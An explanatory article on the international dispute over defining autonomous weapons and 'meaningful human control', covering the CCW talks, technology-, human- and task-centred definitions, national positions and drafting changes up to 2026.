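# Technology-centred, human-centred and task-based approaches to defining meaningful human control over weapons

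## What is being defined, and why the definition is disputed

The most common short definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2013, under the name lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and many of them want humans to keep "meaningful" control over the use of force. They disagree about which weapons fall outside that control. Some look at the properties of the machine, some at the human's part in the attack, and others at the tasks the machine performs alone. Whether autonomous weapons are already in service or do not yet exist depends on which approach is used.

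### The forum

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons because they cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. States add protocols on individual weapons to the convention as they agree on them. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that because the CCW belongs to the law of war, delegates have spent more time on that law and on technology than on human rights or ethics.

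The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. At the Review Conference of November 2026, the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate for treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), although the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The rule also affects wording. Two months earlier, Austria's delegate had complained that a few delegations introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting. Any definition agreed this way must be acceptable to the most reluctant party, and most parties may have wanted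 a different one.

The public debate began shortly before the diplomatic one. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, and Human Rights Watch published a report against "killer robots". In spring 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended a moratorium on developing them. CCW parties took up the subject that year and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Delegations arrived with very different ideas of autonomy. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that these differences had left people unsure which weapons, and which worries about them, were under discussion.

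In 2016 the CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), whose tasks included considering a working definition. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) reports that some delegations in 2017 called it premature or unhelpful even to begin on definitions. In 2018 the group noted that it would be hard to set a threshold of autonomy by technical criteria alone, since autonomy comes in degrees and can vary between functions of the same weapon. In 2019 the group agreed that autonomous functions in identifying, selecting or engaging a target were of "core interest", and the CCW parties endorsed guiding principles, including one that accountability cannot pass to machines.

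In 2023 the GGE received a new mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging whether that instrument would be binding. The group met in formal session for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, working from a draft called the "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. On 4 September 2026 it adopted by consensus a report that includes a characterization of LAWS in paragraph 25. In the CCW, a "characterization" is a working description that falls short of a legal definition. The Review Conference then gave the group until the end of 2028 to elaborate an instrument.

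### What happens in an attack

An attack involves several tasks that a machine might take over. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a truck-mounted enemy air-defence radar parked near a village. Someone has to search the area, detect an object, identify it as the radar and track it if it moves. If there are several such trucks, someone has to rank them and select one. Someone then has to decide whether to strike, carry out the strike and check the damage. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), an earlier paper in the same series, adds the mental work done alongside these tasks: gathering intelligence, interpreting the context and judging whether the attack would be lawful.

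International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires whoever plans or carries out the strike to make three judgements. Distinction means directing the attack only at fighters and military objects, such as the radar truck, and not at a farmer's truck on the same road. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the radar stands beside a full school, the commander has to weigh the likely deaths there against the value of destroying one enemy radar, and may have to leave it alone. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take where feasible: verifying that the object is the radar, choosing a weapon and an hour that spare the villagers, and calling off the strike if a school bus pulls up.

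Suppose instead that the commander launches a munition that circles over the district for hours and dives on any emission matching its target profile, the pattern of sensor readings it treats as a target. The commander has chosen a kind of target, an area and a length of time, but nobody has chosen this truck at this moment. Distinction now depends on how well the profile separates military radars from everything else that transmits, and the commander has to estimate proportionality before anyone knows where or when the munition will strike. If the bus pulls up, there may be no one watching. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of IHL, warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

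Accuracy is separate from autonomy. A satellite-guided bomb can be extremely precise and have no autonomy of the disputed kind, because it flies to coordinates that a human picked. UNIDIR wrote in 2017 that such a bomb carries out exactly a decision someone has already made, whereas an autonomous weapon's target is not settled until after launch.

Autonomous functions do not all raise the same concern. Boulanin sorts the functions of military systems into mobility, health management (such as recharging or detecting faults), interoperability with other machines and people, battlefield intelligence, and the use of force. By 2016 delegates and experts were converging on the view that the last two were the main concern, and that a drone's ability to land itself mattered much less legally. Boulanin accepted this view with a reservation that still holds. Navigation and swarming can determine how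 dangerous a weapon is, and the image-processing software that steers a vehicle has a lot in common with the software that recognises a target.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

People spoke of "human control" over weapons before the phrase "meaningful human control" existed. A group of experts warned in Berlin in 2010 about losing human control over lethal force, and the US directive of 2012 used the term in defining semi-autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, coined "meaningful human control" in 2013 in a commentary on the British defence ministry's doctrine for unmanned aircraft. The organisation shares its name with the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons.

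Article 36 specified that humans should control each individual attack, but others soon used the phrase "meaningful human control" without that specification. By the CCW meeting of May 2014, many states were welcoming the phrase as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it first. UNIDIR found that year that different speakers were asking for control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over single attacks. It listed several reasons for the phrase's appeal. Delegates without technical training could use it. It named an aim that most governments might share, and it did not require them to predict how robotics would develop. It fitted IHL, which presupposes human judgement and assigns responsibility to people, and it left room for ethical objections that tend to be neglected in purely legal or technical discussions.

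The phrase's vagueness probably helped too, since two governments could endorse it and mean opposite things. "Meaningful" might refer to having enough time to stop an attack, or to something else. "Control" might require an operator to make every critical decision, or it might only require engineers to build and test the weapon so thoroughly that it behaves predictably with nobody approving individual targets. Under the stricter reading, the radar-hunting munition is out of control as soon as it starts to search, while under the looser one it may never be.

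UNIDIR was fairly relaxed about the lack of a definition in 2014, noting that treaties on the law of war also leave "unnecessary suffering" undefined. That is a reasonable defence of a principle, but it works less well for a rule that has to distinguish between weapons, because a specific definition can rule out weapons that states already hold. UNIDIR's 2014 paper hints at this problem, citing the American defence analyst Paul Scharre's observation that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards for meaningful control proposed at the May meeting.

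The word "meaningful" has been less accepted in the GGE than outside it. In the session just before the report's adoption in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate described the text as referring throughout to "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript. The session's programme on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) website includes a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The ICRC still asked for meaningful human control by name in November.

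### Three ways of sorting the definitions

An earlier version of the threefold distinction appears in Boulanin's 2016 SIPRI primer. Following Scharre, the primer separates three things people mean when they call a machine autonomous: how much humans take part in what it does, how sophisticated its decision-making is, and which functions it performs by itself. An appendix sorts existing definitions of autonomous weapons into three corresponding groups. UNIDIR's 2017 primer cited that appendix and described three "definitional approaches" that had emerged in the CCW.

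The technology-centred approach defines an autonomous weapon by the machine's technical properties, such as an ability to learn or the lack of a communication link. It follows a long-standing CCW practice in which states describe a physical object by its specifications and then negotiate which versions the description covers.

The human-centred approach defines the weapon by the role left to the human in the use of force. In its best-known terms, people are "in the loop" when the machine needs their input, "on the loop" when they supervise and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when they cannot.

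The task-based approach, which many authors call functional, defines the weapon by the tasks it carries out without a human. In the ICRC's version, these tasks are two "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets, regardless of the technology that performs them.

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Boulanin put the US definition, a weapon able to select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator" after someone has activated it, in the group about the relation between human and machine. The ICRC's nearly identical definition, a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, went into the group about tasks. Boulanin conceded that the classification was an idealisation and that some definitions, such as the Holy See's, mixed several criteria. Almost any definition mentions a machine, a human and a task, so the three approaches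 are best distinguished by which of these a government uses to decide hard cases, such as whether a particular missile is covered. UNIDIR thought the approaches complementary, provided that states took them in the right order.

UNIDIR's typology sorts definitions of autonomous weapons, not theories of meaningful human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" appears in it only under the human-centred approach, as one of the concepts that approach had produced, alongside the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Which weapons are autonomous is a separate question from how much control a human must keep, and the ICRC's definition answers only the first. As UNIDIR read that definition, a weapon can have autonomy in its critical functions and still be lawful.

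Even so, the answer to one question limits the possible answers to the other. In 2020 Germany described LAWS as weapons that "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions about their employment. Under that definition, a LAWS under meaningful human control is a contradiction, and a weapon is not a LAWS if a human took part in the decision. Under the ICRC's definition, whether an autonomous weapon is under meaningful human control remains an open question for each weapon and each use.

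Each approach also suggests its own answer to the question UNIDIR raised in 2014: control over what? Someone who defines the weapon by its technology will naturally treat the machine as the object of control. Control is then something engineers can build in and inspectors can look for, such as a working radio link or software that stops learning before deployment. Someone who starts from the human will ask about the operator's role instead, and whether that person has the information, time and authority to make a difference. On a task-based view, control has to cover particular tasks, so a human who steers the weapon throughout but lets it choose the target has controlled the wrong task.

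These definitions can classify the munition over the village very differently. If it has a reliable link and an abort command, a technology-centred definition based on the lack of a link will not cover it. The operator who can call it back is on the loop, which some human-centred definitions accept as sufficient human control. The munition still selects the truck by itself, so it is an autonomous weapon under the task-based definition. Article 36's original demand for control over each individual attack raises a further difficulty for all of these definitions, because one launch decision could lead to several strikes that no human considered individually.

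### Why no definition is neutral

A rule about autonomous weapons applies only to the weapons its definition covers, however dangerous other weapons may be. This is why many in the GGE came to regard a definition as a precondition for any firm rules, as *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) reports. It is also why some states tried to define "fully autonomous" weapons specifically as the scope of a ban.

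Taddeo and Blanchard give the best picture of how far apart the official positions were, collecting 12 definitions that states and international organisations put forward between 2012 and 2020. The count is slightly too high, because Canada had no official definition and is listed with one its defence department used, Norway said it had not settled on one, and Israel's entry is mostly a warning against saying that weapons "decide" anything. But the definitions still differ widely. France described LAWS in 2016 as future systems that "do not currently exist". Britain required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which Taddeo and Blanchard considered far beyond any machine of the time or the foreseeable future. Switzerland counted any weapon that could even partly replace a human in tasks governed by IHL.

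A government that defines autonomous weapons very narrowly can renounce them without changing its plans. Article 36 made this complaint about Britain, whose statement that it had no plans to acquire such weapons could sound progressive without limiting what it built. It is similarly unclear what would be limited by the pre-emptive ban that 30 states had reportedly endorsed by August 2020, since those states shared no definition of what they wanted to ban. A broad definition, by contrast, covers weapons that armed forces already own, and UNIDIR suspected in 2017 that some states were avoiding defining autonomous weapons at all for fear of casting doubt on the legality of those they had.

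UNIDIR proposed separating description from regulation by first defining the category broadly, then identifying the applications within it that cause concern, and only then deciding what to do about them. Taddeo and Blanchard similarly hoped for a "value-neutral" definition that both opponents and defenders of the weapons could rely on. One can define the weapons without judging them, and the ICRC's definition comes close to this, but it is much harder to write a definition that has no effect on how they are regulated. A state that expects restrictions to follow from a definition will fight over its wording, and UNIDIR acknowledged that political and strategic motives would drive the discussion.

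The dispute extends to single words such as "lethal", which entered the talks through the name LAWS. Taken literally, it could exclude a weapon designed to destroy vehicles or one meant only to injure. One version of the rolling text, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, defined lethality as the capacity to cause death and added that a system stays within the characterization even when its use kills nobody. Later wording dropped the definition and kept a shorter form of the addition. By December 2025, the draft in CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) again stated explicitly that damaging objects or causing injury was not a ground for exclusion. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) told delegates that the draft of paragraph 25 was the foundation for all the provisions after it, and that they must not reduce its scope.

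## Defining the weapon by its technology

The technology-centred approach defines a weapon as autonomous if it has certain technical properties, regardless of who uses it, where, or how closely anyone monitors it. Some properties, such as the lack of a radio link, may still determine whether anyone can monitor it at all. A government taking this approach has to choose the properties and decide whether a weapon needs one or all of them. Most government definitions of this kind require several at once, and each added requirement narrows the category.

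### The properties

The most basic distinction is between automated and autonomous machines. UNIDIR describes an automated weapon as one that runs on "if this, do that" logic, for which humans supply all the answers in advance. A landmine, for example, detonates when enough weight presses on its plate, without deciding anything. NATO's definitions, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, draw a similar distinction. They define an automated system as one that follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, and an autonomous system as one that pursues goals using acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of the situation, and that may take a course of action nobody predicted.

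The distinction is clear for landmines but harder to draw for more complex weapons. Once someone has switched them on, Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and its land-based relative C-RAM fire at whatever matches a stored set of signatures. They still follow an "if this, do that" rule, although the condition is a fairly elaborate reading of sensor data. A neural network trained to recognise tanks and then left unchanged also applies a fixed rule, but the rule came from training, and no programmer wrote it or could easily read it. Whether such a network is automatic depends on whether "predetermined rules" means rules that people wrote or rules that no longer change. Most official definitions do not specify which meaning applies.

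Learning after deployment is easier to define. Developers can train a system on a fixed set of data and then freeze it, or they can let it keep learning in use. States are legally required to review new weapons before fielding them, and a weapon that keeps learning soon differs from the one the reviewers tested. Learning after deployment is probably the best technical criterion, because an engineer can check it and it corresponds to a real legal problem. But it doesn't determine whether a weapon chooses its own targets. A frozen weapon can do so, and another weapon might keep learning only how to save fuel. Learning also differs from having several modes. An operator selects whether the Patriot air-defence system runs manually, semi-automatically or fully automatically.

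Some governments instead define autonomous weapons by the absence of a communication link. UNIDIR objects that connectivity is not a characteristic of autonomy. Armed forces want autonomy for places where communications fail, such as under water or near enemy jammers, but engineers can still give an autonomous weapon a link. Few people call a fire-and-forget missile autonomous just because it gets no guidance from its operator after launch. Links also break. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual also known as JDP 0-30.2, explains that armed British drones have a set procedure for a lost link, such as circling, climbing or flying home. It tells staff officers to make clear to outsiders that an aircraft in this state is not completely uncontrolled. A definition based on links therefore has to specify whether it means a weapon built without one or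 a weapon that has none when it fires.

Unpredictability is often said to distinguish autonomous weapons from automated ones. UNIDIR separates it from unreliability. A system is predictable if people know with high probability how it will act at a particular time, and reliable if it performs consistently well. A torpedo that always veers left is predictable but unreliable. Predictability is difficult to use in a technical definition because it depends on the surroundings as well as the machine. The British manual states that it probably falls as the mission and the environment become more complex, so the same weapon could be predictable over open sea and unpredictable in a town.

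The most demanding property, taken from British doctrine, is an understanding of "higher-level intent". A machine with this property would work from the commander's purpose without needing detailed instructions. If told to keep a road open, it might conclude by itself that it had to drive a mortar team off a nearby hill.

### What the national definitions would cover

France submitted a definition in 2016 that combines several of these properties. It required a total absence of human supervision, meaning "absolutely no link (communication or control) with the military chain of command". The weapon would move, adapt to its surroundings and fire a lethal munition without human validation. France also expected the weapon to be self-learning and unpredictable, though it did not make either a condition. It said the weapon would "most likely" be self-learning because nobody could program every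 scenario of a military operation in advance, especially in a city. The weapon could then select targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set, which would make it unpredictable.

The French definition covers only a mobile, armed robot that the army releasing it can neither contact nor hear from. UNIDIR noted that this excludes any supervised weapon, even one that acts independently, and any weapon that operates alone for long periods but occasionally communicates with its operators. It might also exclude a swarm if each drone is merely automatic. UNIDIR also disputed the forecast about learning. A trained system does not necessarily create new categories of target, and may simply misclassify something unfamiliar as a kind of object it was trained to recognise.

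Jeangène-Vilmer (2016), in *Diplomatie des armes autonomes*, called the French definition very precise and therefore restrictive. France (2021) still reserved the term "fully" autonomous for systems that act without any human supervision or dependence on a chain of command, but now described them as setting their own objectives. It wanted any future rules to exclude automated and remotely piloted systems. A member of France's Defence Ethics Committee reported in War on the Rocks that the committee also understood LAWS as fully autonomous weapons and considered them ethically unacceptable.

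Both governments were describing a distant kind of machine, but the British definition sets a different threshold from the French one. The 2017 British manual defines an autonomous system as one that understands higher-level intent, perceives its environment and chooses between courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". A weapon could therefore be autonomous under the British definition even if a human supervisor is in contact with it throughout, which would disqualify it under the French definition.

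Any weapon below the British threshold counts as automated. The ministry wrote that an automated weapon can carry out complicated tasks but cannot make complex decisions. It put Phalanx and C-RAM in this group and said that a person always sets the limits within which they fire. It also warned that manufacturers often describe weapons as autonomous when the British military would call them automated. In the manual, the ministry considered fully autonomous weapons unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all".

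UNIDIR could not see how anyone would test whether a weapon understood its commander's intent, and in 2017 it expected machine recognition of intent to remain unsolved for some time. That expectation has held up poorly, since commercial AI agents now accept a goal in ordinary language and choose their own steps towards it. They satisfy much of the British wording if understanding is judged by behaviour. If understanding requires something more, it is unclear what evidence could show that a weapon has it. The British wording could therefore cover almost nothing or quite a lot, depending on a question in the philosophy of mind that weapons inspectors cannot answer.

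The British definition also left unclear how to classify weapons that fall between automated and autonomous. UNIDIR asked about a weapon that gets its overall goal from a commander but forms its own intermediate goals, and about one that is sent to a fixed place at a fixed time and finds its own targets there. Neither is obviously automated or autonomous in the British sense, though both raise the concerns that led states to meet in Geneva.

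The British approach won little support from other governments at the GGE's first meeting in November 2017, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies brief *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, which criticised it for pushing the debate far into the future. The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the manual, and Britain now has no official definition. A House of Lords committee recommended one based on identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) rejected this, mainly because campaigners and other states tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. It also raised the concern that a definition based on what a system could do would cover weapons whose controls prevent any autonomous behaviour in practice.

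China's list of April 2018 is narrower still. It gives five basic characteristics of LAWS:

- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire execution of a task
- impossibility of termination once the device has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets"
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

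In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, Wyatt points out that the list's lethality requirement excludes weapons with less-than-lethal munitions and those designed mainly to destroy vehicles. The termination requirement excludes any weapon that a human overseer can override. The word "task" could mean one decision to fire or a whole mission. The law of war already forbids weapons that nobody can use discriminately, so a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would prohibit only what is already illegal.

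An old anti-personnel mine arguably has the first four of China's characteristics. It can kill, it needs nobody's involvement once laid, nobody can stop it remotely, and it does not distinguish a soldier from a child. It lacks only the fifth, "evolution", because it does not learn. There could also be further conditions to meet, because the characteristics "should include but not be limited to" these five.

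The timing of the list attracted attention because China published it a few days before its delegation called for a ban. Lawfare pointed out how narrowly the paper characterised the weapons. Chinese military writing had defined them much more broadly. A 2011 People's Liberation Army definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, covers weapons that use AI to "automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". China (2022) later used the five characteristics to identify "unacceptable" autonomous weapons instead, and said that this classification would not hamper further discussion of how to define LAWS. This use of the list is more defensible, because a government can reasonably propose a narrow prohibition without claiming that no other weapons are autonomous. The objection that the listed weapons are already illegal still applies.

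Russia has no comparable list of technical thresholds. Its working paper for the GGE, Russia (2018), quotes a defence ministry definition that is strangely broad in one respect, since it includes systems that operate autonomously, under remote control or both. But the system must be unmanned and must not be a munition, which excludes the radar-hunting munition over the village, however autonomously it operates. In the GGE, Russia wanted to discuss only future weapons with "advanced" artificial intelligence. It opposed defining LAWS solely by the functions of identifying targets and ordering a strike, because that would include highly automated systems already in service.

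By 2024 Russia was proposing a shorter definition, "a fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" intended for combat and support missions without any operator involvement. This definition describes the object but also sets a condition on the human role. It does not require the system to learn or to lack a link to humans, so in those respects it is wider than the French and Chinese texts. But it excludes ordnance, a large class of weapons that the other two could cover. Russia's approach had changed little by early 2026, when the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) traced its position back to a working paper of March 2024.

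### The case for technical criteria

The argument for this approach starts from the CCW's practice of regulating weapons by their specifications, which can be exact. The convention's 1996 amended protocol on mines, for example, requires anti-personnel mines to give a detector the same signal as at least eight grams of iron.

A second premise is that governments can negotiate criteria of this kind. Delegations that distrust each other can agree on a weight of iron, or on whether a weapon has an abort command, even if they never agree on what makes control "meaningful". Jeangène-Vilmer adds that states could ban some earlier weapons without a precise definition, but that they have no common experience or understanding of LAWS, which makes precision seem more urgent.

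The third premise is that the weapons that states already rely on should remain lawful. Russia argued this most openly in a 2018 paper, which claims that existing automated systems perform some functions better than human operators and are accurate enough to spare civilians, and concludes that states should keep them. If all three premises hold, it makes sense to define LAWS by technical features that current weapons lack. A definition that does not threaten any state's air defences is also much more likely to be adopted in a body that decides by consensus.

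The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021) gives as an example of what the convention can achieve, is, however, a weaker precedent than it looks. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so the test is the purpose of the design, and it sets no limit on wavelength or power. UNIDIR also warns that bargaining over specifications has sometimes distracted states from the harm a weapon does. A data link or frozen software would be a clear criterion, but "understanding" and "exceeding human expectations" would not, and the British and Chinese texts depend on those properties. The wish to protect existing weapons explains why a government would favour a definition, but it is not evidence that those weapons are under human control.

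### Objections

UNIDIR's main objection is that autonomy is a characteristic, not a thing, and can vary between functions of the same weapon, as the GGE acknowledged in 2018. The problem gets worse when several machines work together. Suppose one drone finds trucks, a computer elsewhere ranks them and a launcher fires at the top of the list. Together they select and attack a target, though no single machine does both. A defender of technical criteria can fairly reply that the test should apply to the whole network, but someone then has to decide where the network ends, which loses much of the appeal of describing a physical object.

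Technical criteria also go out of date. UNIDIR expected that any definition based on the state of the art would need constant review, and that new applications could escape it before reviewers considered them, particularly in treaty bodies that are short of money. Criteria set far above the state of the art can also become outdated, as the British definition shows. Russia appears to have recognised the problem too. In its 2018 paper, it asked for a description of the types of weapon covered, but also for wording that allows for their future development and does not "cement" technology.

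Many governments would like to exempt defensive weapons, but technical descriptions do little to distinguish them from offensive ones. A laser that shoots down incoming drones can fire at other things if its operators change the conditions under which it may engage. UNIDIR also gives the example of an autonomous supply convoy with a gun for self-defence, which is not designed primarily as a weapon but has the sensors, mobility and gun of one. A rule separating defence from offence therefore has to govern how people use the machine. This objection does not count against a ban on learning after deployment, for example, because whether a weapon can keep learning does not depend on whether it is used for defence or offence.

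Perhaps the most damaging complaint is that a definition with a high threshold describes a weapon nobody would build. Governments therefore give up little by renouncing such weapons. The Netherlands saw no reason in 2017 for any state to want a weapon "intrinsically not under human control", and according to the British manual, commanders and politicians were highly unlikely to want fully autonomous systems. Wyatt thought it similarly unlikely that a state would deploy a weapon it could not deactivate.

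Banning a weapon before anyone wants it can still be worthwhile. Taddeo and Blanchard grant that regulating future systems may get ahead of the technology, though they find the approach paternalistic and fear it would hamper innovation. At least one of these properties is also realistic. UNIDIR named swarms and submersibles without communications as weapons that people might be unable to stop once launched, so a rule against unstoppable weapons alone could have some effect. The French and Chinese definitions cover almost nothing because they require several properties together, and a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the definition.

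UNIDIR's last objection is that many governments do not feel fluent enough in the technology to join a technical negotiation, and that in the CCW the states that own and use a weapon have often devised the criteria for it. Expert briefings would help those governments take part but would do little to stop weapon-owning states from setting the criteria.

### What losing control means

On this approach, humans lose control because of a property of the machine itself. It may have no way to receive an order to stop, its software may have changed since testing, or its behaviour may be impossible to predict. The loss comes from the design, so it can occur in a factory or during a software update, long before anyone chooses a target, and engineers can reverse it.

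Recent Russian policy takes up part of this idea. In 2025 Russia said that a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene to change how military equipment using AI operates or to deactivate it. It added that states could also ensure human control by means other than direct control, listing increased reliability first. Under that standard, a sufficiently reliable weapon might count as controlled even if nobody supervised it during the attack.

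With a communications link, an abort command and frozen software, the munition over the village would pass a technical inspection for control. It would pass even if its operator were watching several other munitions and never looked at the screen, because the inspection would examine only the munition.

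## Defining the weapon by the role left to the human

The human-centred approach defines a weapon by what people still decide when force is used, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. A weapon is autonomous in a given use if the human role in that use falls below some threshold, so a government has to settle which human decisions count and how much of that decision-making must remain. Because this approach considers what people do, it can identify an inattentive operator whom a technical inspection misses.

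Under this approach, the same weapon can be classified differently depending on how it is operated. A Patriot battery is an ordinary air-defence system in manual mode but may be an autonomous weapon in automatic mode. A gun fired by a tripwire could qualify as an autonomous weapon even though it contains almost no technology. A complex program that recommends targets would not qualify, as long as someone really considers its recommendations.

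Germany's 2020 description sets a low threshold, under which any human part in the decision takes a weapon out of the category. People who demand "meaningful" control want a higher threshold, but many of them use it to write a rule rather than a definition. The United States defines autonomous weapons by selecting and engaging targets, and sets a separate standard for the human judgment they require. Using human control both to define the weapons and to regulate them risks circularity.

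### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers call a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a control loop. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report against killer robots popularised three labels for a person's place in that loop. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot use force without that person's command, as with a remotely piloted Reaper drone, whose crew picks the target and releases the missile. A human is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself but that person supervises it and can override it, as when a sailor stands ready to stop Phalanx. A human is "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives on them.

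These labels are easy to remember, but they give a person's position without showing what the person can do there. Someone in the loop may have ten seconds to judge a symbol on a display, while someone on the loop may have half an hour and live video. Most people would say the second person has more control, yet the labels rank that person lower.

An attack also involves several loops, and calling the whole arrangement "human in the loop" hides how the human's role can differ between them. If software finds a truck, identifies it as a radar and puts it at the top of a list, and an officer then approves the strike, the officer is in the loop for firing but may be out of it for the steps that selected the target.

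Whether a human is "out of the loop" depends on which stage of the weapon's use is considered. The crew that launches a Harpy chooses the area and the kind of target, so a human is in the loop at launch. Like the Harpy, an artillery shell cannot be recalled once fired, but it is not called autonomous.

Calling a human supervisor "on the loop" implies that they have time to react, but the label still applies when nobody could press the stop button in time. Singapore's delegate raised this problem in Geneva in the final week of the GGE's talks, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. The delegate said that threats to an air-defence system can arrive within seconds, and that a human would probably be unable to intervene meaningfully in that time.

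### The main formulas, word by word

Governments have mostly moved from the labels to phrases that directly describe what humans contribute. These phrases differ in the noun, the adjective and what humans are supposed to control, although they look interchangeable.

"Meaningful human control" has the most demanding noun. Control implies that a person can affect what the weapon does. The adjective rules out token involvement but sets no level. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for CCW delegates, were candid about this. They treated "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept needed further collective definition, and often left the word out. (Moyes was managing partner of Article 36.)

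The American standard replaces control with judgment. The Pentagon's directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise judgment before launch and have no influence afterwards, so this wording does not rule out weapons that nobody can recall. It also covers the use of force in general, whereas Article 36 wanted control over each attack. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and a computer may perform some functions better than a person. The paper adds that less human involvement might be more appropriate in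 some cases.

That position is coherent, but it leaves unclear what would violate the standard. A commander who delegates nearly everything can claim that the little left to humans was the appropriate amount. The standard is also changing. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency report based largely on the Washington Post.

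In 2017, the Netherlands defined autonomous weapons by the human role before and after launch. Humans decide to deploy the weapon, understanding that the attack "cannot be stopped by human intervention" once launched. The weapon then selects and engages targets that match predefined criteria, without human intervention. The Dutch government held that people could still keep meaningful control over such a weapon through the "wider loop" of decisions around an attack, including the choice of target criteria and weapon, planning in time and space, the estimate of civilian harm, and the assessment of damage afterwards.

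If the munition circling over the village has a working abort command, it falls outside the Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon because someone can stop the attack. Without that command it meets the definition, but on the Dutch view it may still be under meaningful human control because the commander set the target profile, the area and the duration. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objected that this view leaves the weapon free of human restraint after deployment, which they considered deeply problematic where civilians are present.

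The CCW's formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", includes both judgment and control. Pakistan explained the difference between them in 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21. Human judgment covers questions such as whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Human control is the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target or method. A supervisor might have only one of the two, for example by seeing the school bus but having no abort command, or by having an abort command but no view of the road.

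"Context-appropriate" resembles the American "appropriate", but it requires a government to justify a lower level of human control by the circumstances of use, and presumably not by convenience. In the December 2025 rolling text, the phrase applied to the "use and effects" of LAWS, so it also covered what happens after a weapon is released.

### How "context-appropriate" disappeared

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that a draft of 8 November 2024 would have prohibited the use of LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Under that draft, the human role would have separated lawful weapons from unlawful ones. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that during the 2025 consultations, the chair asked delegations which contextual factors should determine how much control is required and when.

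By 18 December 2025, the rolling text no longer contained that prohibition. It stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. These included a responsible chain of command; limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements; preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters; and a way to deactivate the weapon or have it neutralise itself. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack such control, and was less concerned with which term the text used.

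Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had also moved the phrase from the part of the text on existing law to the part on obligations specific to LAWS. The move bears on a dispute over whether existing humanitarian law already requires human control. If it does, the phrase only makes that requirement explicit. Otherwise the phrase creates a new rule, and governments that want no new rules have a reason to resist it.

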